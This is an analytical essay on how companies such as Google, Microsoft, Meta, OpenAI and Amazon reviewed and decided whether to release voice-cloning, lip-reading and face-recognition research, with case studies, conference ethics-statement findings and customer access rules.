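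Other researchers had already reached the opposite conclusion about data. *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models* (Barnett, 2023) quotes the makers of Guided-TTS 2, a system that also needed ten seconds of speech. They pointed out that anyone can get ten seconds of a celebrity's speech from YouTube, and they withheld their code.

*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a survey, reports that copying a voice from a clip of about three seconds is now the most popular use of such systems in the research literature. Reviewers should take seriously its point that the people who gain most from needing so little audio are those who can't have the speaker record more. A business needs the speaker's permission, and a speaker who gives it can usually record much more than three seconds. Those who can't get more include fraudsters as well as patients who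 have already lost their voices.

Google may still have been right to clear the paper in 2018. Chen and colleagues compared their method with contemporary ones, including one that used five seconds of audio, so holding back the paper would have delayed voice cloning very little. But within five years the decision was a poor precedent. Reviewers could guard against this by recording the facts their decision depends on. Here they might have written "reopen if a system works from a phone recording", a condition VALL-E would probably have met.

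### The lip-reading paper

The lip-reading research that Google changed in 2018 had to include a clear statement of its benefits and limits. Google didn't name the paper, but *Large-Scale Visual Speech Recognition* (Shillingford, Assael et al., 2018) fits the description closely. Its system learned from 3,886 hours of YouTube clips of people talking. On a test set, the system had a word error rate of 40.9%, while professional lip-readers had a rate of 86.4% even when they knew the topic and the first few words.

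Software that reads lips twice as well as a professional could help someone eavesdrop through a camera, but the researchers presented it as a way to help people who can't speak aloud, such as patients after a tracheostomy, an operation that opens the windpipe through the neck. Medical experts wrote an appendix on this use. The researchers also stated that the model works well only on high-quality video of someone facing the camera within a certain distance.

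These limits are real but not very strong. Shillingford and colleagues kept only clips in which the face was turned by at most 30 degrees and the eyes were at least 80 pixels apart. A better lens can meet the pixel requirement. The researchers also tested the model on a collection of talks that included faces in full profile and very short clips. Its error rate was 55.1% on the whole collection, compared with 47.0% on the clips that met their usual conditions. The best earlier system had a higher error rate on the whole collection, 57.9%.

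According to Google's description, the review changed what the paper said but not the system. Honest wording is still useful. A police force that reads about the method's limits might decide not to try it on ceiling cameras, and a hospital learns how to set up its equipment. But mentioning patients in the introduction won't stop someone who wants to eavesdrop.

### The paper on fooling deepfake detectors

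The third case involved an attack on a deepfake detector. Deepfakes are realistic images or videos of a person that software has altered or generated, and online platforms use detectors to find them. In early 2020, researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley found five ways to fool a leading detector. The survey *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (2024) credits Carlini and Farid with this result. The researchers changed fake images so slightly that people would hardly notice, and the detector then did worse than chance.

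The Google researcher asked for a review. Google's reviewers saw that people could learn from the paper how to get fakes past a platform, but that the makers of detectors could also learn what to fix. They approved it, and the researchers presented it at a workshop at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. Google withheld the model the researchers had used so that nobody could use it to evade detectors.

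This was probably the right decision. If the reviewers had kept the weakness secret, platforms would have kept trusting a detector that a determined attacker might have beaten anyway. Withholding the model made the attack slower to copy but didn't prevent copying, since the paper described the method. Other researchers soon extended the attacks to more detectors, as *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* recounts. In its account, Google doesn't say whether anyone warned the platforms before publication. Such warnings are standard practice for software flaws, and requiring one would have been easy.

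### What Microsoft's researchers wrote about VALL-E

An ethics statement, in a paper or on a project page, describes the risks of the work and how the authors will handle them. In a short statement in the 2023 paper, VALL-E's makers warned that people might use the model to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification, and said it was possible to build a detector for its output. They ended by promising to "put Microsoft AI Principles into practice when further developing the models."

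The 2024 paper repeats the promise word for word. It adds that the experiments assumed the speakers had agreed to be copied, and that a version for real use should include a way to get the speaker's approval. *VALL-E R* (2024), a paper on another variant, has almost the same statement. The three models have similar risks, so the repetition doesn't prove that nobody thought about them. But the wording barely changed while the copies went from nearly as good as real recordings to better than them on one test.

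However, on Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, the project's web page for the first model, the researchers say that the model is for research demonstration only and don't mention the principles. On the page for VALL-E 2, Microsoft calls the model purely a research project and says that it doesn't currently plan to build the model into a product or let more people use it. It also tells people where to report abuse.

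The sentences differ a lot in how much an outsider could check:

| What the researchers wrote | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| They will put the company's principles into practice | Nothing, because they name no step, date or person |
| It is possible to build a detector | Whether one exists, though they didn't promise to build it |
| A version for real use should get the speaker's approval | Whether a released product asks for approval |
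| There are currently no plans for a product or public access | Whether the model is on sale or online, but not what Microsoft plans |

The last of these is the most useful, but it is weaker than it looks. It covers only one model, so it did not apply to VibeVoice, a different speech model that Microsoft released a year later. The word "currently" also allows Microsoft to change its plans without breaking its promise.

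The assumption about consent is also easy to check, and it doesn't hold up well. For one listening test of VALL-E 2, the researchers copied the voices of 40 LibriVox volunteers. Some of them might gladly have agreed, but the researchers only assumed that they had.

A reviewer could also have looked at what the VALL-E 2 paper discloses. The researchers trained the model on public audiobooks, used free software for turning sound into data and back, and needed only 16 graphics processors of a type that was already several years old. They also showed that 10,000 hours of speech worked about as well on one test as 50,000, so anyone who wants to rebuild the model now knows they can do it with much less data. A reviewer might consider cutting that result, but it is also one of the more useful findings for small laboratories with honest aims, and cutting it would be hard to justify when so much of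 the rest of the method is public.

### Making a vague sentence checkable

The promise to put the principles into practice could become something like: "Before we give anyone outside Microsoft access to VALL-E or a later version, we will publish a detector for its output. We will test the detector on recordings of at least 500 people and report how many cloned clips it misses and how many real clips it wrongly flags."

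This version specifies what has to happen and when. On the day Microsoft released a model, a journalist could look for the detector and the two error rates. Both rates matter because a detector that flags every clip never misses a fake but also flags every genuine recording. The number of people matters because a few unusual voices can distort the result, as in tests of speech recognition.

Microsoft could keep this promise and still publish a bad detector. The authors could add a maximum error rate, but they may not know in advance what rate is achievable. A detector that works on the day of release may also fail once people learn to fool it, as Carlini and Farid showed for images. Researchers also have good reason to be careful about making promises on behalf of a large company, especially if they may leave before the release.

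The authors can describe the past more precisely than they can predict what the company will do. They could state that they tested a detector and it missed 4% of the clones, that they didn't test one, or that reviewers approved an impact assessment on a certain date.

### What studies of many papers found

The VALL-E paper did more than most in its field by including an ethics statement. Barnett screened 884 papers and analysed the 171 that were mainly about models that generate audio. Of these, 65% mentioned a benefit to society and only 9% mentioned any harm, mostly in one to three sentences. Only two of the 32 papers on text-to-speech discussed harms. Barnett did all the coding alone and didn't count statements on linked websites, so the true share of papers that mention harm may be a little higher, but hardly enough to change the overall finding.

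Most researchers write an ethics statement when a conference requires one, as NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, did in 2020. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that about 10% of authors had opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable". The average statement was 169 words long, and authors tended to write more about good effects than bad ones. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, while those in health papers averaged 265, perhaps because a patient is easier to imagine than the eventual user of a general method.

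*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that authors had limited official guidance. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference sent ethics advisers 13 papers that reviewers had flagged but that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

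Requiring an ethics statement can also lead to many statements with little content. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared two music technology conferences. At ISMIR, where the statement was optional, 28% of the 2024 papers had one. At NIME, where it was compulsory, 49 of 50 papers on AI had one, but few authors wrote about much more than funding and how they had recruited participants.

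Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on AI music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of the 25 discussed copyright infringement. By comparison, 45% of the ISMIR ethics statements that discussed harms mentioned it. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging that infringement is possible. If so, company researchers may find it hardest to write frankly about risks that could lead to lawsuits.

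The best evidence on whether ethical criticism changes research comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They followed papers that reviewers at the ICLR conference had flagged for ethical concerns and that the conference had then rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found 446 that the authors had later resubmitted or published elsewhere, and compared the versions:

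| What changed in response to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 (49%) |
| Mainly the wording | 153 (34%) |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 (17%) |

These figures may make researchers look worse than they are. A flag can be mistaken, and in most of the 25 cases Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Their sample also leaves out authors who dropped a project because of a flag. But they noticed that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author they interviewed described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

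By the same standard, Google's lip-reading case was a change of wording. The other two cases would count as changes of procedure, since the company decided not to release something. Two of three is a higher share than 17%, but Google chose which cases to describe, so they may not be typical.

A company has an advantage over a conference in reviewing research. It can review a project before anyone collects data, whereas conference reviewers usually see a paper after the researchers have finished the experiments. Conference reviewers also lose their influence as soon as they reject a paper, because the researchers can submit it elsewhere, but researchers at a company can't avoid its review by submitting to a different company.

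### What conferences now ask for

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors now say whether their research follows the conference's code of ethics and whether the paper discusses both good and bad effects on society. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a justification.

Authors can do this well or badly. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to check whether other papers are reproducible, answers yes and explains that its tool could relieve overworked reviewers but might also change the trust on which peer review depends. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025), a vision paper, justifies its answer by saying that it discusses positive and negative impacts, "especially in the resource limited application", which almost repeats the question.

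ICLR reviewers can tick a box to send a paper for ethics review. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, according to Nishi and colleagues. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, gives authors extra space for an impact statement. ISMIR's page is still optional, and Barnett and colleagues complain that some audio conferences leave no room for a statement. Specialist conferences such as Interspeech and ICASSP for speech, and CVPR for vision, set their own rules. Rules can also change quickly, as when NeurIPS changed its rules twice in two years, so a team should read the current call for papers before it starts writing.

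Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and what they did about it. This would take little effort and would make it harder to resubmit a paper until it reaches more lenient reviewers.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Companies also review papers for quality and for content that might embarrass them. In late 2020, these purposes became hard to separate at Google. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had co-written the *Gender Shades* audit, was a co-author of a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from web text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

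Gebru objected that the criticism was anonymous and that managers had made the demand without first discussing it with the authors. She set conditions for staying at the company, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. Google said it couldn't meet her conditions and was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, defended the decision, saying that the authors had sent the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters replied that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that conference reviewers are normally the ones who check whether a paper cites enough earlier work. The paper passed peer review and appeared at a conference in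 2021.

A company can reasonably ask for time to read a paper that carries its name, and missing citations are a fair criticism. But authors can usually add them in a few days, so they seem a weak reason to demand a withdrawal. The paper also didn't give anyone a tool for fraud or surveillance. Google had an obvious conflict of interest, whatever its managers' motives, because the paper criticised a technology that was becoming central to its business.

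Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* refers to the episode without naming Gebru. After "a prominent researcher left", the company updated its research review process "to increase consistency and transparency". It appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures and more than doubled its employee retention team. That year its senior council also let research on large language models continue "cautiously" but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review.

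The sentence about consistency and transparency has the same weakness as the promise in the VALL-E papers. Google didn't say whether reviewers now have to give their names, put their reasons in writing or let the authors reply, and these were the things Gebru had complained about.

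## Deciding whether to release code and model weights

After a company approves a research paper, it still has to decide whether to release the code and the model weights. The code contains the instructions for training or running the model. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's help. They can be small enough to fit on a memory stick. The smaller version of Qwen3-TTS, a speech generator from China that can copy voices, is a 2.52-gigabyte download, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

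### Five ways to release a model

The table starts with the option that leaves a company the most choices and ends with the one that leaves it the fewest.

| Option | What researchers can do | What misusers can do | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Study the method and try to rebuild it | The same, if they have the skill, data and computers | Not the paper, but it still controls the model |
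| Demonstration | Look at or listen to examples, and sometimes try a few of their own | Very little | The whole demonstration |
| Hosted service | Test the model on their own material, but not examine its insides | Make fakes without technical skill, if they get past the provider's checks | One user's access, or the whole service |
| Vetted access | Work with the model or its output on agreed terms | Little, unless the vetting fails or somebody leaks the files | Access to a hosted model, but not files it has handed over |
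| Open weights | Examine, change and retrain the model | The same, with nobody watching | Almost nothing |

A company can move down this table whenever it likes, but it can't move back up from the last row.

Vetted access is hard to classify because it can mean either a login or a set of files. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) shows the difficulty with files. The researchers made recordings with cloned voices and admit that the original speakers never specifically agreed to this, so they restrict the recordings to approved, non-commercial research. If somebody makes a valid objection, they remove the recordings from later versions, but a laboratory that already has the earlier version may still keep it.

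Once a company releases model weights, every download is a complete copy that keeps working even if the company deletes the original. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the company has to find the people who break it. Researchers similarly kept using MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset, after Microsoft withdrew it.

Once a company releases a model's weights, it can't fix the copies people have downloaded. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish voice-cloning service whose developers kept the weights. They admit that they don't yet watermark the audio, and that the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones is the user's own statement of consent. These gaps are serious, but the developers can close them for every user with one update. If they had published the weights, people could keep using the old version.

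### Google's rule on text-to-speech models

Google's reviewers cleared the 2018 paper on copying voices but not the models behind it. After several more speech projects reached the senior executives, the company made this a general rule. In 2020, Google reported that it had decided not to open-source text-to-speech models "due to the risk that they could be put to nefarious use".

In a blog post from the same year, Google explained how the executives reached the decision. They weighed better products and accessibility against the risks of voice mimicry, media manipulation and defamation. They approved the technology for Google's own products, but only with user consent and with privacy and security measures on the device. They also recognised the value of "adding layers of barriers" for people with bad intentions, to make harm less likely. The argument is sensible because it doesn't depend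 on the barriers stopping everybody.

As Google describes it, though, the rule covers every text-to-speech model, even one that can only speak in a single invented voice. Such a model could still be used to read out propaganda, but it would be much less useful for impersonating a particular person.

Google's releases since then are the best check on whether the rule still holds. Google DeepMind lists many open models, including ones for translation, medical images and phones, but describes none of them as generating speech. Google Cloud's documentation for *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*, a model in Google's main open family, lists text as the only output. Some of the smaller Gemma 4 models accept audio but can't generate speech. *MyMentorLLM* (2026), which used AI to simulate psychotherapy patients, had to add a separate program to turn Gemma 4's text into speech.

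Google builds speech generators but keeps them on its own computers. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the company had made Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a cheaper version available through its cloud platform in September 2026. Both can copy a voice from a 30-second sample, and Google requires developers to get the speaker's consent. The company's announcement, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026), describes them as its most expressive audio models yet.

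The rule seems to have held for six years, at least for Google's main models, though Google could have released the weights of a small research model elsewhere. It is also unclear from the evidence whether Google withheld weights out of caution or for business reasons, since it charges for speech generation and would have a reason to keep the weights private even if nobody ever misused them.

The rule doesn't cover everything that helps people build a speech generator. In March 2026, *WAXAL* (Siyavora and Diack, 2026) announced that Google was opening a large collection of recordings in 27 African languages for speech recognition and text-to-speech. The recordings will help developers whose languages the large companies have neglected, but they could also help somebody build a voice cloner.

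Developers can also build speech generators on Google's open text models. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice cloner that outside developers built on one of them, T5Gemma. They published the weights and urged users to consider watermarks and consent checks. Google's rule still serves a purpose, because the developers had to find speech data and train the model themselves. Withholding T5Gemma would have achieved little, because developers can build on other companies' text models. VibeVoice, for example, uses one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

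### VibeVoice, date by date

Microsoft released VibeVoice's code and weights on 25 August 2025. By 4 September it had taken the code offline, and a volunteer had put up a backup. Microsoft posted its explanation about unintended uses on 5 September.

Microsoft has since changed its explanation. A copy of the repository preserves the earlier wording, in which Microsoft said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not have met this condition, because nothing it did to the repository would affect the copies people already had. The sentence was still there in December. In the current version, Microsoft says only that it has removed the speech generator's code. This is more accurate, but it no longer suggests that the code might come back. Microsoft doesn't explain the change.

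Even the removal was only partial. Microsoft's page marks the online demonstration as disabled but still links to the weights of the smaller of the two original models. The company can't supervise how people use those weights, as it could with the demonstration.

The larger model is also easy to find. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers it for download with an example of voice cloning. The model runs with a widely used software library, so people don't need the code that Microsoft removed.

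On 3 December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller real-time version that starts speaking after about 300 milliseconds. This time it supplied a fixed set of voices and told users who wanted a different one to contact the team. It said it did this to reduce the risk of deepfakes and to get the first words out quickly. Later that month it added voices in nine more languages. The restriction makes particular sense for a fast model, because a fraudster on the telephone has to reply within a second or so.

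The French company Mistral made a similar choice with its model Voxtral TTS. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reported that the downloadable version has fixed voices and that customers can add their own only on Mistral's platform. This lets researchers study the model while the company keeps control of voice cloning, which is also the part businesses are likely to pay for.

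Limiting a speech model to fixed voices makes voice cloning harder but may not prevent it. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) reports that withholding the voice-copying part of another open model "removed a convenience but not the capability". A company should therefore test what the released parts can do together before assuming that nobody can clone a voice with them.

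Researchers are also trying to protect particular people. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) proposes training a voice cloner so that it can no longer copy speakers who object. This may also affect people who sound like them. The method protects only people the developers know about, so it would do more for a famous actor who complains than for a pensioner who has never heard of the model.

### What a review before release could have foreseen

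VibeVoice's developers foresaw the misuse. The model card, which people copied along with the weights, lists uses that Microsoft did not intend, including cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent (for example, for ransom or to get past a voice check) and passing off fake audio as a genuine recording. Any reviewer who read the card would also have known about these uses.

A review could have examined the safeguards more closely by asking which would still work after someone downloaded the model. According to the model card, every audio file has a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark, and the developers log requests to detect abuse and publish statistics every quarter. The disclaimer and the watermark depend on software that runs on the user's computer, where Microsoft can't enforce them. Logging makes sense for a hosted service, but it is hard to see how Microsoft could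 log what people generate on their own computers.

Microsoft limited VibeVoice's intended use to research on realistic dialogue, but it released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with software. The licence would probably have allowed somebody to make a comedy podcast with VibeVoice, even though that was outside the intended use.

It is also hard to judge how bad the misuse was, because Microsoft mentioned "instances" of unintended use without saying what they were or how many it had found. They could have been attempted frauds, which Microsoft should have expected, or harmless podcasts, in which case the company reacted strongly to something it had practically invited.

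No reviewer could have predicted how many people would misuse VibeVoice or how soon, but Microsoft could have found out by offering it as a hosted service first. If eleven days of public use were enough to reveal a problem, a trial would probably have revealed it too, and Microsoft could then have switched the service off. The company had been more careful with VALL-E 2, which it kept as a research project in 2024.

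### Voicebox, Voice Engine and BASE TTS

Meta, OpenAI and Amazon all held back voice cloners in 2023 and 2024, and all cited misuse. They withheld different things.

Voicebox, which Meta announced in June 2023, could match a speaker's style from two seconds of audio and had a word error rate of 1.9%, compared with 5.9% for VALL-E. In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta said it would not release the model or the code "at this time". It shared a paper and audio samples, and described a detector that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

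Meta had open-sourced another multilingual speech generator a few weeks before, so it evidently didn't object to releasing speech models in general. Its rule seems better than Google's because it focuses on models that can copy people. Later in 2023, Meta put a successor, Audiobox, online as a demonstration with a watermark.

Others could build on the paper without the code or weights. In October 2024, researchers released F5-TTS, an open voice cloner that uses the same basic method and the same kind of training task. Meta's decision therefore delayed an open model of this type by at most 16 months, and perhaps less, because other open voice cloners had appeared in the meantime.

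OpenAI let people use Voice Engine with preset voices but withheld the ability to add new ones. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), it previewed the model, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample, and said it would not release it widely for now. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the same model had powered ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023 and six preset voices for developers since that November. OpenAI had hired actors for these voices.

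A small group of partners did get that ability. They had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let individual users create their own voices. Doctors at one partner, a hospital group, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. Google's researchers had hoped for this use in 2018, and it didn't require anyone to publish the weights.

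OpenAI also said that a broadly released service should verify that speakers are knowingly adding their own voices, and should refuse to create voices too similar to those of prominent people. A company can meet these requirements and an outsider can test them, unlike Microsoft's condition that misuse be impossible before release. In June 2024, OpenAI said it would also limit the speech of its next model, GPT-4o, to preset voices. Google's September 2026 service, which copies voices for cloud customers, is closer to the broad release that OpenAI had put off.

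In February 2024, Amazon's researchers described BASE TTS, a speech model with almost a billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), trained on 100,000 hours of public-domain speech. They wrote that it could create voices for people who had lost their own, but that they would not open-source it because the same ability could be misused. In May, Amazon added a billion-parameter speech generator with a few preset voices to Polly, its paid cloud service. Like OpenAI, it sold the technology but withheld the ability to create new voices, which it considered dangerous.

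The reasons these companies gave are plausible, but they have also become formulaic. *Scaling Audio-Visual Speech Generation enables Versatile Transfer*, an anonymous paper about a model that describes pictures aloud, has an ethics statement that closely follows Meta's wording. The researchers withhold the trained model "for now", as Meta withheld Voicebox "at this time". Other researchers can't tell from either phrase what would change the decision, though they can at least partly tell from OpenAI's two conditions.

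### Image and video generators

Google made a similar decision in May 2022, when its researchers presented Imagen, a model that generates images from written descriptions. They released neither the code nor a public demonstration because they were worried about misuse and bias. The model was trained partly on unfiltered web data, and it tended to generate people with lighter skin and to portray jobs according to Western gender stereotypes.

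Three months later, Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. Google's decision to withhold Imagen had therefore failed to keep image generators away from the public by the end of that summer. Google began offering Imagen to cloud customers in 2023.

Withholding Imagen was more useful against stereotypes than against misuse. A rival's release gives misusers another tool, but it doesn't correct the faults in a company's own model. Google had a reason to hold Imagen back until it had worked on these faults, whatever Stability AI did.

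Microsoft set a much stricter condition for releasing VASA-1, a 2024 system that turns one photograph and a recording into a video of the person talking. It said it would not release a demonstration, a product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly. Nobody can be certain of that even for everyday tools, so the condition, taken literally, is a permanent refusal, and Microsoft would have been clearer if it had said so.

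### Whether withholding still helps

The case against withholding a voice cloner is easy to make today because plenty are available to download. If a fraudster can get a good one elsewhere, keeping another secret protects hardly anybody, and honest users lose a tool they could have studied or improved. Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* describes Pocket TTS, an open model from January 2026 that runs on an ordinary processor and can copy a voice from any audio sample. Willison showed a web page where people could try Qwen3-TTS's voice cloning for free, without installing anything.

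Open models have also caught up with some of the best commercial ones. Pinggy's *Best open source self hosted text to speech models* reports that Breeze TTS 2, whose developers published the weights in August 2026, ranks above a leading commercial model from ElevenLabs. VibeVoice's larger model is far down the same list. The ranking concerns speech in general, not how well a model copies a particular person, so it is only rough evidence about cloning. Still, someone looking for an open speech generator today would have little reason to choose the one Microsoft withdrew.

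People who favour withholding reply that it can reduce harm without preventing it. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 calls a year with an open voice cloner and 10% succeed, so there are 1,000 victims. If a company then releases a better model that raises the success rate to 12%, there will be 200 more victims a year. Had there been no voice cloner before, and had fraudsters who merely pretended to be a relative succeeded 2% of the time, the same release would have added 1,000. The existing model greatly reduces the harm added by the new one but does not eliminate it.

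Now suppose the new model is also much easier to install, and fraudsters make 15,000 calls with it. There are 1,800 victims, 800 more than before, and most of the increase comes from the easier installation. This supports Google's argument about layers of barriers. A determined criminal will get past them, but many fraudsters are not very determined or not very good with computers. This is also a reason against releasing a polished program with clear instructions, even if the model is ordinary.

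Delaying a release can also help if people use the time to prepare. OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices to confirm customers' identities, and a bank that stopped in 2024 was safer when open voice cloners improved. For a bank that did nothing, the delay only postponed the problem. Delay also hurts patients, as well as small laboratories that can't afford to train their own model.

The evidence on fraud can't settle the argument over releasing model weights, because it is very hard to work out how much fraud comes from open weights. Victims rarely know what software a caller used, and police often don't either. Voice cloning certainly does harm. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in a copy of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. In May 2025, the FBI warned that people were sending AI-generated voice messages that impersonated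 senior American officials.

Analysts identified the software used for the New Hampshire call. The voice apparently came from ElevenLabs, which runs a hosted service. Keeping the weights private therefore didn't prevent the call. But the company could suspend the user's account, whereas developers can't cut off someone who has downloaded their model.

Withholding weights still seems worthwhile for a model that copies voices clearly better than open models or is much easier to use. If a model is only as good as the open ones, withholding its weights offers little protection, and the company should put more emphasis on the benefit to researchers. Removing VibeVoice's code after eleven days probably achieved very little, since anyone who wanted the model could get a copy. A hosted trial in August 2025 would have been far more useful.

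### A short decision procedure

A team that has built a speech or image generator could work through the decision like this:

1. Find the best comparable model that a stranger can already download. Test both models on the same people's voices or faces, and compare how hard they are to install as well as how good the results are.
2. List the likely misuses and the safeguard against each one. Cross out every safeguard that would not work on somebody else's computer.
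3. Choose the most restricted option that still serves the people the model is for. A hospital needs a service that works, not the weights. Researchers who build detectors may only need a large set of samples.
4. If there is still a good reason to publish the weights, run the model as a hosted service for a few months first. Record what people do with it, and let someone outside the team decide whether to go ahead.
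5. If the answer is no, write down what would change it and set a date to look again. By then an equally good open model may exist, and the refusal may be hurting only honest users.

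## Controlling what customers do with speech and face technology

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it and for what. Its AI principles are promises about its own work, so they don't bind a bank that rents a face recogniser and never agreed to them. To apply the principles to customers, the company has to write them into its contracts or build them into the product.

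Microsoft offers its riskiest speech and face services under limited access, so customers must apply and state an approved use before using them. Everyone who buys its AI services must also follow a code of conduct, and Microsoft can cut off customers who break it.

### Applying for Custom Neural Voice

Microsoft's text-to-speech service comes with ready-made voices, but only limited access customers can create a new one with Custom Neural Voice. This restriction was already in place when Custom Neural Voice became generally available, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Custom Neural Voice in limited access*. A company whose advertisements feature a well-known character, for example, could use software to voice the character in phone menus and training videos instead of bringing the actor back to record each one.

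Only "managed" customers, who work directly with a Microsoft account team, can apply. They fill in a form and choose a use from a list. If their use isn't listed, they can't have the service, but they can suggest the use on a feedback form. When Microsoft extended these rules to existing customers in 2022, it recommended allowing ten days for an application. Approved customers may use the voice only for the approved purpose, and Microsoft may later ask them to reconfirm the details. The conditions still applied in May 2026, when Microsoft (2026) explained them on its support forum to a developer asking about custom avatars, which are synthetic videos of a person speaking.

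The managed-customer rule means that Microsoft deals with customers it knows, but it probably favours large customers more than well-intentioned ones. A small speech clinic might not qualify for access that a defence ministry would easily get.

Microsoft also requires a spoken statement of consent from the speaker, because approving the customer doesn't show that the speaker agreed. This applies both to professional voices and to "personal voice", which needs only a short sample. The speaker reads out a text that Microsoft supplies, and Microsoft can compare that recording with the ones used to build the voice.

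Suppose a man wants to copy his ex-wife's voice from her old voicemail messages. He has no recording of her reading the statement, and if he reads it himself, the voices won't match. But he could use an open voice cloner to fake her reading it, and whether he gets caught would then depend on how well the check detects synthetic speech. It may not do so reliably, since Chen and colleagues found in 2018 that speaker-verification software could hardly distinguish copies from real recordings on one of their test sets.

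Microsoft has stricter rules for customers who let the public make voices in an app. The app must give each user a new script to read at every recording session and reject recordings made earlier. Users may copy only their own voice, and they can have it removed at any time from the recordings, the voice model and the app. The developer can do this by deleting the voice, which is much easier than removing one photograph from a large image generator.

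The ban on earlier recordings makes fraud harder, but it also excludes some of the people with the best reason to want a copy of their voice. Read literally, Microsoft's rule would have required an app to turn away the young patient whose doctors restored her voice from a school video.

### Applying for face recognition

Microsoft introduced limited access for face recognition in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to get approval. It withdrew its emotion and gender classifiers the same day. Customers must register both to check whether a person is who they claim to be and to search for a person among many. The same restriction covers face identification and celebrity recognition in Video Indexer, Microsoft's video analysis product.

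Customers setting up Microsoft's face service must also agree that it won't be used "by or for" a police department in the United States. A software company that resells the service to a sheriff would break this agreement, and so would the sheriff. Customers can still lie, but they can't easily claim later that they didn't know about the ban.

### The code of conduct now in force

Until 2025, Microsoft had separate codes for generative AI, its face service and text-to-speech. In February of that year, Microsoft replaced them with a single Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, and it issued version 2.0 on 1 April. These are the rules that matter most for voices and faces:

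| What a customer might want to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Identify people by face or voice | Forbidden without Microsoft's approval |
| Infer emotions from faces or speech patterns | Forbidden |
| Infer gender, race, religion or exact age | Forbidden, except for some lawful government uses under independent courts |
| Track people or identify them in real time | Requires their valid consent |
| Collect faces from the internet or security cameras by untargeted scraping | Forbidden if it is for a face recognition database |
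| Use face recognition by or for state or local police in the US | Forbidden |
| Imitate a person's voice or image | Requires explicit consent, and forbidden for politicians and officials even if they consent |

The emotion rule is broader than Microsoft's 2022 decision, which was about faces. For example, a call centre can't use Microsoft's services to detect anger in callers' voices.

Another rule bars police anywhere in the world from using real-time face recognition on body or dashboard cameras to look for suspects in uncontrolled settings. The banned use is almost exactly the traffic-stop system that Microsoft refused to support for a law enforcement agency, so the company seems to have turned a decision about one customer into a rule for all of them.

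Some of the wording leaves gaps. The ban for American police names state and local departments, so a federal agency could argue that it is exempt. A customer who searched for named people, as Microsoft's researchers did when they built MS-Celeb-1M, could also argue that the search wasn't "untargeted."

Other rules are so broad that it is hard to know what they forbid. Customers may not use the services in any way that "can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society", which could describe many ordinary products. Microsoft decides at its sole discretion who has broken the code and whether to cut off their access. This lets it act against abuses that nobody foresaw, but honest customers can't easily predict what the company will do.

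### Labelling synthetic media

Under the same code, customers must disclose that a voice, image or video is synthetic, so that people aren't likely to think they are dealing with a real person. They may not use the services to find and remove content credentials, which are marks or data in a file that record where it came from.

Microsoft also watermarks speech made with personal voice to show that it is synthetic and which voice the customer used. In one of Microsoft's examples, a trip-planning assistant thanks a listener in English, Chinese and French in the same copied voice. If somebody spread a clip of that voice with a false story, an investigator with the right detector could trace the clip to the service.

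Disclosing synthetic speech in a spoken or written notice helps the listener, but only honest customers will do it. A watermark doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, but it only helps people who have a detector. A mother who answers a call from somebody who sounds like her son can't hear the watermark and almost certainly has no detector. Neither measure helps when a fraudster uses an open model that adds no watermark.

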